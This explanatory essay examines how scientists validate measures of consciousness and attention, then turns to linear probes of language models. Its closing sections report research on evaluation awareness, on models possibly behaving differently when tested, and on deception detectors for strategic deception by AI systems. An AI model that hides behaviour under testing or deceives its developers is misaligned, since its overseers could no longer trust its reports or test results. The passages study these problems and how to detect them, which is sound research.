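Signs of consciousness that work in people may fail in other creatures or in machines. Davoody Benı (2026), in *Bootstrapping and Its Discontents in Consciousness Science*, argues that the meaning of such signs drifts when researchers apply them to systems built differently from us. If several signs agree in a new kind of system, they may show only that it resembles the human cases researchers used to choose the signs. He compares this with the difficulty of finding one definition of computation that fits both Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and chips designed to work like neurons.

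The early history of thermometers contains a similar mistake. Between 1733 and 1743, Johann Gmelin recorded a temperature of −120°F in Siberia and trusted it because he believed that a thermometer, unlike the senses, could not be wrong. The mercury had frozen, but the thermometer still gave a reading, and the reading alone did not reveal the error.

Later researchers managed to measure such temperatures. In 1837 Claude Pouillet used an air thermometer to check a thermocouple, which produces an electric current that depends on temperature. With the thermocouple, he measured the freezing point of mercury as −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that. According to NYU's notes, Pouillet had no proof that any of these instruments was right at such temperatures. But they worked on different principles, so it would have been a strange coincidence for them all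 to be wrong by the same amount.

A researcher who studies fish could make the same reply to Davoody Benı if the signs of consciousness were as different as a gas and an electric current, but it isn't clear that they are. Overriding a response and noticing a changed pattern might both depend on flexible control of behaviour, which a fish or a machine could conceivably have without any conscious experience. Agreement between the two signs would then be weaker evidence than Pouillet's.

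### Starting with constructs instead of theories

Before testing theories of consciousness, Fazekas and his co-authors suggest setting aside the auxiliary hypotheses and identifying what each theory's main construct consists of in the brain. Both a global workspace and local recurrence (feedback within sensory areas) can be described by how strong a neural signal is, how long it lasts, and how far the feedback spreads. Global workspace theory requires high values of all three, while the theory that local recurrence is enough for consciousness requires only intermediate values. Researchers could then study which combinations of values occur with consciousness, without first deciding which theory to defend.

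They give working memory as an example of how this can change a theory. Researchers had often used working memory to explain what the global workspace is. But experiments suggested that people can keep information in working memory outside the focus of attention, and perhaps even without continuous neural activity. Supporters of the theory now say the workspace includes only the items that a person is attending to and actively maintaining.

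Critics can reply that this approach has the same starting problem. A researcher can measure a signal's strength and duration without a theory of consciousness, but she must sort the trials into conscious and unconscious ones to find out which values go with consciousness. Michel and Phillips would disagree about how to sort blindsight trials. Fazekas and colleagues can fairly answer that their tests would depend on fewer assumptions at a time, so a failure would be easier to trace. Regnault's test had the same advantage over De Luc's. This advantage helps most where people already agree on how to sort the trials.

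### When rounds correct errors and when they entrench them

According to NYU's notes on his later chapters, Chang measures progress by improvements in qualities such as accuracy and scope. He does not use closeness to the truth, because nobody can check that. Researchers can assess these improvements, but a scheme can improve in every round and still be a poor one.

Josiah Wedgwood, the potter, measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. Converted to Fahrenheit, his scale put the melting point of gold at 5,237°F. Critics using other methods gave estimates from 1,301 to 2,590°F. The modern value is about 1,948°F, so the critics were closer. At the time, however, each of their methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's. Their main advantage was that they roughly agreed with one another, although they could all have been wrong.

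The same thing could easily happen in psychology. Suppose a researcher has six tasks that are meant to measure resistance to distraction. Three of them really measure speed and correlate 0.5 with one another. The other three do measure resistance to distraction, but noisily, and correlate only 0.2 with one another. Any speed task correlates 0.1 with any distraction task. In each round she drops the task that agrees least with the rest:

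| Tasks left | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| 3 speed, 3 distraction | 0.20 |
| 3 speed, 2 distraction | 0.23 |
| 3 speed, 1 distraction | 0.30 |
| 3 speed | 0.50 |

Her measure becomes more coherent every time, and by the end she has removed everything she wanted to measure.

She could have avoided this by including a check that did not depend on the tasks agreeing. For example, she could make the distractors stronger. Scores on a test of resistance to distraction should then get worse, especially for people who are easily distracted, whereas scores on the speed tasks might hardly change. She would have to decide beforehand that scores hardly changing would count against the tasks. Otherwise, she could do what the supporters of the two theories of consciousness did and blame the distractors.

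It also matters whether the older standard can still count against the new one. Thermometers replaced touch, but if a thermometer had read lower in boiling water than in snow, people would have thrown it away. A researcher who drops every task that correlates poorly with her best three has no such safeguard. She could add trials to one of the rejected tasks to make it more reliable, then test it again. If its correlation with the other rejected tasks rose while its correlation with the speed tasks stayed low, she would have evidence that she had been discarding the wrong tasks.

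## Whether to keep, divide or drop the concept of attention

Improving a measure of attention in rounds makes sense only if attention is worth measuring as one thing, and psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether it is. Some would stop using the word, some would give it a single definition, and others would accept that it has several. Another proposal is for laboratories to coordinate their experiments before they try to explain anything.

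### Dropping the word

*There is no such thing as attention* (Anderson, 2011) argues that psychologists reverse cause and effect when they write that attention speeds up responses or makes neurons fire more. In Anderson's view, the cause is something the experimenter changes, such as the direction of an arrow, and "attentional" is a convenient label for the result, such as faster responses. Calling attention the cause therefore adds nothing. He suggests deleting the word from an explanation to see whether any content is lost.

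Anderson applied this to his own work. He and a colleague had recorded from neurons in the temporal lobe while varying when a visual target was likely to appear. The neurons fired more when the target came at the more likely time, and he had reported this as an effect of "temporal attention". But he had varied probability. If probability is the cause, firing should change in proportion to how well the cue predicts the target's timing. Attributing the effect to "temporal attention" gives no prediction of how much firing should change.

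Anderson would replace attention with the terms of Bayesian decision theory, which combines the prior probability of each possible situation, the evidence for it, and the costs and gains of acting. Experimenters can set all of these. A rough calculation shows how this might work for spatial cueing. Suppose a participant presses the key once the odds that a target has appeared on one side, as opposed to no target at all, reach a fixed level. With a cue that is right 80 per cent of the time, the prior probability of the target's actual side is 0.8 after a valid cue, 0.5 after a neutral one and 0.2 after an invalid one. The light has to make up the difference:

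- neutral compared with valid: 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times as large an increase in the odds
- invalid compared with neutral: 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 times as large an increase

If the light multiplies the odds by the same factor every millisecond, the delays are proportional to the logarithms of these numbers. The cost should then be ln 2.5 / ln 1.6, or about 1.9 times the benefit. Posner's twelve volunteers had a cost of 31 ms and a benefit of 17 ms, a ratio of 1.8. The match may be luck, since it is one ratio from a few people, but the calculation comes close to the measured ratio without using the concept of attention.

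An account based only on probability does less well with Posner's other result, that people showed a cost but no benefit when the likely location stayed the same for a whole block of trials. They had reason to expect the target there, just as they did after a cue, so the account predicts a benefit. Anderson could reply that participants did not use the probability when nothing prompted them to. But he would then need a term for whether people are using what they know about a location, which is roughly what Posner meant by attention.

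Anderson admits that his own terms could become circular too. If people respond faster to one of two equally likely and equally easy-to-see targets, a researcher might infer that it is worth more to them and then explain their speed by its worth. To avoid this, he recommends measuring worth separately. He gives the example of Itti and Baldi, who calculated how surprising an event is from how much it changes the probabilities in a model. They found that this number agreed well with where people looked, although the two could have differed.

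Ten years later, Anderson (2021), in *Stop Paying Attention to Attention*, wrote that he felt his original arguments still stood.

### Starting from known circuits

Hommel and colleagues add that researchers use "attention" for both the problem and its solution. Some mean the limit on how much a person can process at once, and others mean the ability to cope with that limit. The word also leads to disputes that no experiment seems able to settle. For more than four decades, neuroscientists have argued about whether the posterior parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, directs attention or represents intentions to move. Its neurons respond according to both where an animal is attending and which movement it is planning. Hommel and colleagues think the brain may not divide its work according to the everyday distinction between attention and intention.

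They propose to see how much behaviour they can reconstruct from circuits that scientists already understand fairly well, starting with the tectum, which corresponds to the superior colliculus in humans. Lampreys, whose ancestors separated from ours about 550 million years ago, have one circuit there for escape and another for approach. A lamprey threatened from two directions can escape by averaging the two responses. But if it averaged its responses to food 30 degrees to the left and food 30 degrees to the right, it would swim between them and reach neither, so one response has to suppress the other. The animal withdraws from one thing to deal with another, which is close to how William James described attention.

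Hommel and colleagues then add circuits that evolved later. Primates have partly separate pathways in the cortex for looking, reaching and grasping, and each pathway selects its own targets. This would help explain why people preparing to grasp are better at noticing an object of unusual size, while people preparing to point are better at noticing one in an unusual place.

This approach brings back part of the old definition. Hommel and colleagues want to study "behaviorally relevant selection processes". Every neuron that responds to some stimuli and not others is selecting, so they have to say which selections are relevant, which requires knowing what the animal is trying to do. Yu, Krauzlis and colleagues (2021) could do much the same experiments as Hommel's group, but in *What is attention?* they keep the word "attention" and define it as "the set of evolved brain processes that leads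 to adaptive and effective behavioral selection".

They might still expect different results. A researcher who believes in a single attentional system has to explain why scores on conflict tasks barely correlate, whereas Hommel and colleagues never expected them to. Their approach is also less circular, because researchers identified the lamprey's circuits by stimulating them and watching the animal move, without using any attention task. If a model built from such circuits could not reproduce the cueing effect in people who keep their eyes still, that would count against it. However, researchers would still choose which effects to reproduce from a list drawn up by people who thought they were studying attention.

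More recently, the vision scientist Ruth Rosenholtz described banning the word "attention" from her laboratory for a year, in a symposium talk called *Attention in Crisis*. She thinks some methods for studying attention may have uncovered mechanisms of peripheral vision instead. For example, people might search slowly for a red E because they see letters poorly away from the centre of their gaze.

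Ma, Kim and Varastegan, commenting on an article that proposed dismissing attention, argue that doing so risks "conceptual voids" unless something better replaces it. They also argue that people would have limited resources to allocate even without the limits of peripheral vision. The first objection is fair against dropping the concept without a replacement, but Anderson and Hommel's group both offer replacements. Even if dropping the word left a gap in our vocabulary, that would not be evidence that the word had named anything.

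### One definition for every task

Wu (2024), in *We know what attention is!*, agrees with the sceptics that common scientific claims about attention contradict one another when combined into a single theory. He argues that the experiments are sounder than the theories, because the standard tasks rely on the working idea from his encyclopedia article that people attend to whatever they select for a task.

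This makes selection for a task sufficient for attention. In an earlier blog post, *What is Attention?*, Wu argues that such selection is also necessary, so that attending to something is selecting it for action. He takes the idea from the psychologists Alan Allport and Odmar Neumann. "Action" here includes thinking and automatic behaviour as well as deliberate movement.

Wu avoids the circularity by starting with the task. A neuron's firing rate varies, and nobody would connect this variation with attention if it hadn't occurred when an animal had to select a stimulus. In another talk, *Does Anyone Know What Attention Is?*, Wu relates this to the vision scientist David Marr's scheme for explaining the mind, in which researchers establish what a system does as well as how it does it. If every attention task turned out to use the same neural mechanism, which would surprise Wu, researchers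 could decide that the mechanism is attention.

Some cases of attention seem to involve no action. Wu gives the example of a loud bang that grabs someone's attention before they have chosen to do anything. He answers that people typically turn towards the noise or wonder what it was, and that both count as actions. A reader of the blog post imagined a patient who is awake but paralysed during surgery and can't help attending to the pain. Wu replied that the patient can't stop thinking about the pain. Another reader suggested that the brain might still be preparing movements that the body can't make.

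These replies work, but they make the definition hard to test. If thinking about a pain counts as selecting it for action, it is hard to imagine attending to a pain without selecting it. The sufficient condition is more useful because experimenters can check whether a task requires selection.

By Wu's standard, a researcher measures attention by whether people perform such a task better than they could by guessing. Someone who detects a target after an invalid cue has still selected it, and so has attended to it. The cueing effect of 31 ms may therefore show how much longer they took to select the target, but not that they attended to it less.

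In *The Philosophical Landscape on Attention*, Jennings defines attention as prioritization by a subject, meaning the whole person or animal. She points out that a gumball machine selects a gumball without attending to it. A neuron can also select a location, by firing only for light that falls there, but this isn't attention either, because what a single neuron selects need not affect what the organism does. Unlike Wu, she does not require the prioritization to be for the sake of action.

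On this account, stronger firing in area V4 would be evidence of attention only if it depended on the subject's priorities. Researchers could check this in a person by keeping the display the same and telling them to attend to something else. If the firing changed with the instruction, it would be hard to attribute the change to the stimulus alone. Researchers can't instruct a monkey this way, so they have to infer its priorities from how it responds to rewards and cues. They would then have to infer the subject's part in directing attention as well as attention itself.

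It would be hard to decide between Wu and Jennings by experiment. If someone lies in a garden listening to a blackbird for no particular purpose, Jennings can say that they are attending to the song, while Wu has to find some mental action that the song guides. Asking the person to describe the song would not help, because it would give them an action to perform.

### One word with several meanings

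A concept can also be useful without having the same meaning everywhere. Taylor (2023), in *Attention as a patchwork concept*, compares attention with hardness. Engineers test the hardness of steel by pressing something into it and measuring the dent. Rubber springs back, so this test would make it seem harder than steel. Engineers measure its elasticity instead. For ceramics, they measure how fast sand wears the surface away. These are three different properties, and none is the one correct meaning of hardness.

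Taylor finds that the meaning of attention varies along four dimensions, and compares three kinds of research:

| Dimension | Cueing in adults | Looking in infants | Brain imaging in adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Whole person | Whole infant | Two areas of visual cortex |
| Technique | Cue a place and time the response | Show several objects and track the eyes | Scan the brain during a visual task |
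| What counts as attending | Responding faster after a valid cue than an invalid one | Looking at one object rather than the others | Activity that matches an earlier recording of attention to that place |
| What the concept applies to | Adults and cued stimuli, even away from the gaze | Infants and whatever they look at | Adults and parts of the display |

Researchers measure attention in different ways because they have different questions and face different practical obstacles. Infants can't follow an instruction to keep their eyes still and attend to the left, so researchers record where infants look. Researchers who study bees record which stimulus the bee flies to.

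Taylor uses these differences to explain a dispute about unconscious attention. Kentridge and colleagues cued people to where a target might appear, then showed the target and immediately masked it with a second stimulus. People responded faster when the cue was valid, even though they sincerely denied seeing the target. By the standard of the cueing task, they had attended to something they were not aware of. The philosopher Jesse Prinz disagreed, because he defines attention as making information available to working memory, and the participants could not report the target. Taylor thinks the two sides partly use different concepts. But Prinz also suggested that eye movements might explain the results, and researchers can test that suggestion however they define attention.

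An eliminativist could accept all three meanings, give each its own name and drop the general word. Taylor answers that researchers need the general concept to invent new measures, because it gives them a rough strategy. They can offer a subject several things to select from and find a way to measure which one the subject selects. A scientist working with a new species could start with this strategy. Its usefulness doesn't show that researchers need the word "attention", since Hommel and colleagues could follow it under the name "selection".

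A bigger worry is that each laboratory could defend its own measure by claiming its own meaning of "attention". For example, an infant may look at a face while listening to a voice behind it. A researcher who defines attention by gaze can't say that her measure missed the infant's attention to the voice. Bridgman had the same difficulty when he held that each way of measuring length defines a separate concept.

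One of Taylor's own examples suggests a way to avoid this. Datta and DeYoe showed people a display like a dartboard and told them which segment to attend to. Participants kept their eyes on the centre and pressed buttons to report the segment's colour and the direction of its lines, while a scanner recorded the matching activity in visual cortex. In a second experiment, participants secretly chose a segment. The researchers identified it from the scans every time, checking their answers against what participants told them afterwards. Because they tested the brain measure against another kind of evidence, they could have found it to be wrong. A patchwork of meanings is much more useful when researchers can use one part to correct another like this.

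### Sorting the definitions

Researchers who keep several meanings of attention need a way to say which one they are using. Kaldas (2022), in *Attention: a descriptive taxonomy*, sorted definitions from the literature into three main groups. *Behaviourist* definitions identify attention by what people observably do, *phenomenal* definitions by what attending is like for the person, and *mechanistic* definitions by the processes that produce the behaviour and the experience. The mechanistic group is the largest, and Kaldas divides it into definitions based on the brain's parts, on their operations and on how they are organized.

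He illustrates the groups with an experiment in which people count the passes in a basketball video and often fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game. On a behaviourist definition, those who miss the gorilla did not attend to it because they could not report it. On a phenomenal definition, they did not attend to it because it never dominated their experience, and on one mechanistic definition, because they devoted too little processing to it.

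The example also shows what is wrong with some definitions of attention. If attention were any access to information, people would have attended to the gorilla as soon as its image reached their eyes. If it were simply a spotlight on a place, they should have noticed the gorilla when the ball passed right in front of it.

Kaldas also separates a behaviourist definition from a behavioural marker, which is useful for the cueing task. A researcher who treats faster responses as a marker of attention can discover that they sometimes occur without it, which would be impossible if attention were defined as faster responses. The taxonomy helps readers see which claim a paper is making, but it doesn't test the definitions. It can include bad definitions as well as good ones, because Kaldas set out to describe how people use the word.

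### Agreeing on tasks before explaining

Clear labels do not help much if laboratories that share a definition use tasks that engage different capacities. Sullivan (2016), in *Construct Stabilization and the Unity of the Mind-Brain Sciences*, raises this problem for Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver. They had argued that psychologists describe what a capacity does, and neuroscientists complete the explanation by adding the parts of the brain that do it. Sullivan replies that the two explanations fit together only if both are about the same capacity. Craver later co-wrote the paper on the cycle of kinds, which treats this difficulty as serious.

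Her main example is the water maze, in which a rat has to find a hidden target with no cues near it. Richard Morris designed the maze to study how animals learn places, and at first concluded that it isolated this ability. In 1990 he, Howard Eichenbaum and a colleague found that rats with damage to the hippocampus, the structure thought to support place learning, could still succeed in the maze, so other kinds of learning had to be involved.

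Neurobiologists used the maze to study molecules. When they blocked a type of receptor in the hippocampus, rats did badly, so they concluded that the receptor was part of the mechanism of "spatial memory". In 1995, Bannerman and colleagues ran further tests to find out what the rats had failed to learn, and found that blocking the receptor probably disrupted non-spatial parts of the task as well. The neurobiologists had shown that the receptor mattered for performance in the maze, but they didn't know which capacity it helped to explain.

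Sullivan concludes that laboratories need to agree on:

- how to define the capacity in general terms
- which tasks are best for studying it
- when two tasks measure the same capacity

She wants researchers with different backgrounds to design, interpret and revise tasks together, because she does not think that neuroscientists can do this alone or that psychologists can do it once and leave. In the water maze, people trained in cognitive psychology exposed the fault by asking what the animals had learned. She gives two American projects on mental illness as examples of such collaboration.

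Agreeing on when two tasks measure the same capacity is itself the problem that started the circle. Laboratories could also agree too soon. Many laboratories studying monkeys measured attention in similar ways before Luo and Maunsell separated sensitivity from the criterion, and this agreement had helped to hide the difference between the two. It would be safer for laboratories to share one task for comparison and keep using others, which could reveal a fault in the shared task.

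### One experiment under each position

These positions lead to different interpretations of the finding that monkeys with a silenced superior colliculus missed changes at a cued location, even though the cue still affected neurons in MT and MST. The last column of the table gives an experiment that each position suggests.

| Position | Did attention fail? | What to test next |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson | The question adds nothing, because the monkeys stopped making full use of the cue | Whether performance still changes with the cue's reliability and the reward |
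| Hommel and colleagues | One selection circuit failed while others worked | Whether the monkeys improve when nothing on the other side competes |
| Wu | Yes, if the monkeys no longer selected the cued patch for the task | Whether they missed changes in patches they had selected |
| Jennings | Only if the monkey as a whole no longer gave the patch priority | Whether another sign of its priorities changed |
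| Taylor | Yes by a behavioural meaning, no by a neural one | Whichever meaning suits the purpose |
| Kaldas | A behavioural marker failed and one mechanistic sign remained | Which kind of definition the researchers had in mind |
| Sullivan | Nobody can say until laboratories agree on the capacity | Whether the same pattern appears across several agreed tasks |

Hommel's group takes the greatest risk with its experiment. If the colliculus settles a competition between possible targets, monkeys should do much better when only one patch is on the screen. If they did just as badly, competition would be the wrong explanation for this deficit. Anderson's approach would also fail if the monkeys responded normally to changes in probability and reward but still missed changes on the affected side. Taylor and Kaldas could accept any of these results, since they are describing how scientists use a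 word. Wu could accept them too, but his definition reveals a gap in the original finding. A count of missed changes does not distinguish a monkey that failed to select the right patch from one that selected it but failed to see the change.

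## Measuring a concept inside a trained neural network

Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial neural network, which nobody can do in a monkey's brain during a change-detection task. They can also repeat the recording exactly and alter any neuron. But they still have to define a concept such as truthfulness before they can look for it in the network, so the bootstrapping problem arises here too.

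### How a probe works

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. It breaks a text into short pieces and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every piece by a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called *activations*. To find out whether these numbers carry information about a concept, researchers train a *probe*, which is a simple classifier. They proceed in four steps:

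1. Collect texts and label each one 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent.
2. Run the texts through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Find a direction in the activations, meaning a weight for each number, that separates the two groups.
4. Score new texts by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results.

Suppose each text has only two activations, which average (3, 1) for positive reviews and (1, 2) for negative reviews. The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract the negative average from the positive one, which gives weights of 2 and −1. The average positive review scores 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 and the average negative one scores 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. A new review with activations of 2.5 and 1.2 scores 3.8, so the probe classifies it as positive.

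Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as its *AUROC*, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In signal detection theory, AUROC equals the share of correct choices when an observer picks which of two places contains a signal.

The labels contain the researcher's definition of the concept. For example, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) labels true answers and positive Yelp reviews as 1. Experimenters use the arrow in spatial cueing in the same way, to determine where attention is supposed to be. If the labels count sarcastic praise as positive, a probe that also counts it as positive will look accurate.

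Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that research with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in activations, including grammatical categories and sentence length. They add that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

### Two scores with the same accuracy

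A high AUROC does not show that a probe measures the intended concept. Let T be the target, here whether a restaurant review praises the service. Let N be a *nuisance*, an attribute that differs from the target but may go along with it, here whether the review praises the food. One probe's score is T, and another's is T + 0.5N:

| Service | Food | T | T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 0 |
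| Bad | Good | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good | Bad | 1 | 1 |
| Good | Good | 1 | 1.5 |

Both scores are at least 1 for every review that praises the service and at most 0.5 for every other review, so both probes have an AUROC of 1. But rewriting just the sentence about the food changes only the second score.

Probes pick up nuisances because nuisances help predict the labels. Suppose 90 per cent of reviews that praise the service also praise the food, and 90 per cent of those that criticize the service also criticize the food. A probe that responded only to the food would rank a good-service review above a bad-service one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and would tie with probability 0.18. Counting ties as half, its AUROC for service would be 0.90, even though it didn't detect service at all.

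Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, took this further with a network that classifies images. They trained a probe to detect horses, for example, and collected 50 images that it wrongly classified as containing a horse. They then trained a second probe to pick out those images. Across 148 concepts, these second probes, trained without any examples of the concept, were right 74 per cent of the time on new images, compared with 81 per cent for ordinary probes.

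They conclude that ordinary probes depend heavily on things that merely accompany the concept, such as a horse's surroundings. The experiment does not quite show this, because the first probe was trained on images of horses and then used to choose the second probe's training images. If it chose cows because they have four legs and a long face, the second probe learned something about horses from them. But the result shows that a probe can reach 74 per cent accuracy even when none of the training images labelled as containing the concept contains it.

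### Changing only the nuisance

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, measures how much the argument about T and T + αN matters in practice. The experiment used two language models released in 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and four combinations of target and nuisance. For each combination, Klein fitted 70 standard probes, varying the layer and the method of finding the direction. In the main condition, the nuisance matched the target in 90 per cent of the training texts.

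Klein then compared new texts with versions edited to change the nuisance but not the target. People had written the edits to the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the others. In the biographies, for example, the model swapped first names, pronouns and words such as "woman". Klein divided the average change in a probe's score by the gap between the two target classes. A shift of 1 means that the edit moved the score as far as changing the target would, and 0 means no net change.

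The table gives the range of shifts among probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one:

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Man or woman | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation, such as "not" | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
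| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First person, such as "I" | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

On the restaurant reviews, the best Qwen probe had an AUROC of 0.97. For some equally accurate probes, changing the opinion about the food (the nuisance) moved the "service" score most of the way from one class to the other. Replacing neutral words with synonyms hardly moved the scores, so editing alone did not cause the shift. More accurate probes were not reliably less sensitive to the nuisance. The rank correlation between accuracy and this sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings.

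Checking that the score responds to the target would not have exposed the problem, because the score of every leading restaurant probe moved by about the full gap when an edit changed the opinion of the service. In the terms popularized by Campbell and Fiske's matrix, the probes had convergent evidence but lacked discriminant evidence.

The two Amazon settings help show where the sensitivity comes from. In ordinary reviews, "not" and similar words are about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while "I" is equally common in both. Yet when Klein made both negation and the first person match the target in training, the probes came to depend on the first person at least as much as on negation. When Klein trained on texts in which the nuisance and the target were unrelated, the net shift almost vanished for biographies and Amazon reviews. It shrank for restaurant reviews,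 but individual scores still moved by a median of 0.25 with Qwen, in partly cancelling directions.

Researchers can't always find balanced training texts, so Klein also tried replacing accuracy as the rule for choosing a probe. The new rule selects the probe that best ranks texts in which the target and the nuisance disagree, such as reviews praising the service and criticizing the food. For Qwen, this lowered the average shift on restaurant reviews from 0.69 to 0.54 and reduced AUROC by 0.012. Klein then added probes fitted to the activations after removing the directions that distinguish the nuisance within each target class. With these available, the same rule lowered the shift to 0.34 on restaurant reviews and from 0.22 to 0.03 on biographies. AUROC fell by an average of at most 0.007 in any setting.

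This improvement takes little effort, but it requires labels for the nuisance, so a researcher has to think of the nuisance first. The rule could also fail if used alone, because a score that reversed the nuisance would rank the conflicting texts perfectly.

Klein's test also needs another measure of the target, to check that each edit left the opinion of the service unchanged. Klein used two other language models for this. Both accepted only 41 per cent of the restaurant edits. One model agreed with human labels about as often as one person agrees with several others, and the other was much stricter. Including the rejected edits gave larger shifts on restaurant reviews but left the ranking of the probes much the same.

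Klein acknowledges that agreement among the judges was only poor to moderate, that the accepted edits may be unrepresentative, and that further checks found mistakes in some of them. The study also covers only linear probes, two moderately sized models and a specified set of nuisances, so a probe that passes could still be sensitive to something nobody tested.

### When the wording decides the result

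Researchers sometimes build a direction from two sets of prompts instead of labelled examples. They have done this to study *evaluation awareness*, whether a model's activations encode that someone is testing it. Test results would be misleading if a model behaved differently when tested. To find the direction, researchers record activations for prompts that announce a test and for prompts that look like ordinary use, then subtract one set's average from the other's. They score each model by how well its direction separates tests from ordinary use in a further set of texts, and compare the scores of small and large models.

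*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of presenting the same tasks as ordinary use, making 36 pairs. On four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, one pair gave a correlation of 0.94 between the score and the logarithm of model size. Two other pairs, which announced the test in the same words and differed only in how they presented ordinary use, gave −0.02 and −0.82. Depending on the pair, a researcher could have concluded that larger models are more aware of being tested, less aware, or neither. Two earlier studies had disagreed about this, and both of their results fall within Noël's range.

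Correlations across four models can easily be positive or negative by chance, and Noël calculates that the mixture of signs alone would prove little. The stability of each pair's result is better evidence. When Noël divided the scoring texts into two halves, a pair's correlation with model size in one half largely predicted its correlation in the other, so the wording, not random noise, was making the difference.

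Noël analyses the scores with generalizability theory, which Cronbach and others developed for psychological tests to divide the variation in scores among its sources. Only 0.8 per cent of the variation came from differences between models that held across wordings. Much more came from different wordings ranking the models differently. Averaging over wordings reduces this variation, but adding more test questions cannot. As an invented example, if true differences between models have a variance of 4 and each wording adds a variance of 9, the reliability with one wording is 4 / (4 + 9) = 0.31. With nine wordings, it is 4 / (4 + 9/9) = 0.80.

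Noël also recommends roughly nine, but only if models really differ as much as published scores suggest. Given the differences measured among these four models, adding wordings could not raise the reliability above 0.54.

The scoring texts also differed in format. The "test" texts were multiple-choice questions, and the "ordinary use" texts were real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.993. A direction that tracked only the multiple-choice format would therefore have seemed to track evaluation awareness. When Noël scrambled the labels used to build one study's directions, the resulting directions still reached between 70 and 116 per cent of the published scores.

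The main figures come from four closely related models. Two other model families showed the same pattern but with different magnitudes. Noël claims only that this score is a poor way to find out whether models register being tested, not that they fail to register it.

### Whether the network uses what the probe detects

Even a pure score might measure something that makes no difference to the network's behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined this possibility with a probe that separates true statements from false ones. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively and had it judge statements as true or false. To break the probe into components, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that approximates a set of activations by combining a few standard directions, called features. Theirs had 16,384 features.

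The researchers ranked the features twice, once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. The researchers then removed features and counted how often the answer changed. Removing features that ranked high in both changed up to 27 per cent of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1 per cent.

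Other results in the paper count against the conclusion that the probe mostly detects things the model ignores. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18 per cent of answers, so the direction does affect them. The features ranked highest for sensitivity also changed only 5 per cent of answers when removed on their own, so the second list was not a good guide to what caused the answers. The small overlap is therefore weak evidence, because both lists are imperfect. When the researchers chose features by how much they actually contributed to the probe's score, taking account of how active they were, removing 16 of them changed nearly 18 per cent of answers. These results support a narrower conclusion, that a probe's weights do not reveal which features affect behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues also studied only one model and one layer.

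Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found a sharper separation for toxicity (abusive language). When they removed features in Gemma-2-2B that contributed to a toxicity probe's score but not to the next word, the average score fell from 103 to 41 and the next word never changed. Removing features that contributed only to the next word changed it every time but barely changed the score. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features lowered the score by less than a third and changed the next word in a quarter of cases.

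These results form a double dissociation, but they do not show that toxicity is a by-product with no function. Suppose a model is continuing a harassment report that quotes an insult, and the next word is "removed". The model may need to register the insult to continue the report sensibly, even if doing so does not affect this word. Whether the concept was "there" depends on which effect a researcher decides to count, as it did with the monkeys whose cortex still responded to the cue while their performance suffered.

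Accuracy may still help indicate which directions matter. In three models, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed directions associated with giving in. Removing the directions that scored 0.63 and 0.71 had no effect, while removing one that scored 0.78 reduced the behaviour by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, as the paper acknowledges, but the 0.63 result shows that a probe can score significantly better than chance even when removing its direction does not change the behaviour.

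### Detecting deception

People can usually agree on whether a review praises the food, but they disagree about which examples to label deceptive. A deception detector that worked on activations would be valuable because a capable system trying to deceive its developers might behave perfectly whenever they tested it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody can yet establish whether such a detector works. To validate one, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive and others they know to be honest.

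Smith and colleagues are interested in *strategic deception*, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. To label an example, a researcher therefore has to know what the system believes and what it is trying to do. Smith and colleagues describe three ways to get this wrong.

Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door. One could find out more by watching whether it gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be aiming to mislead her.

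The model may also be playing a part, in which case its false statements are no more deceptive than an actor's lines. In one honesty test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but it also described itself snapping to attention, as a character in a story might. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in the test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

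Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think Gemini may have come to believe this, in which case its answer was false but honest.

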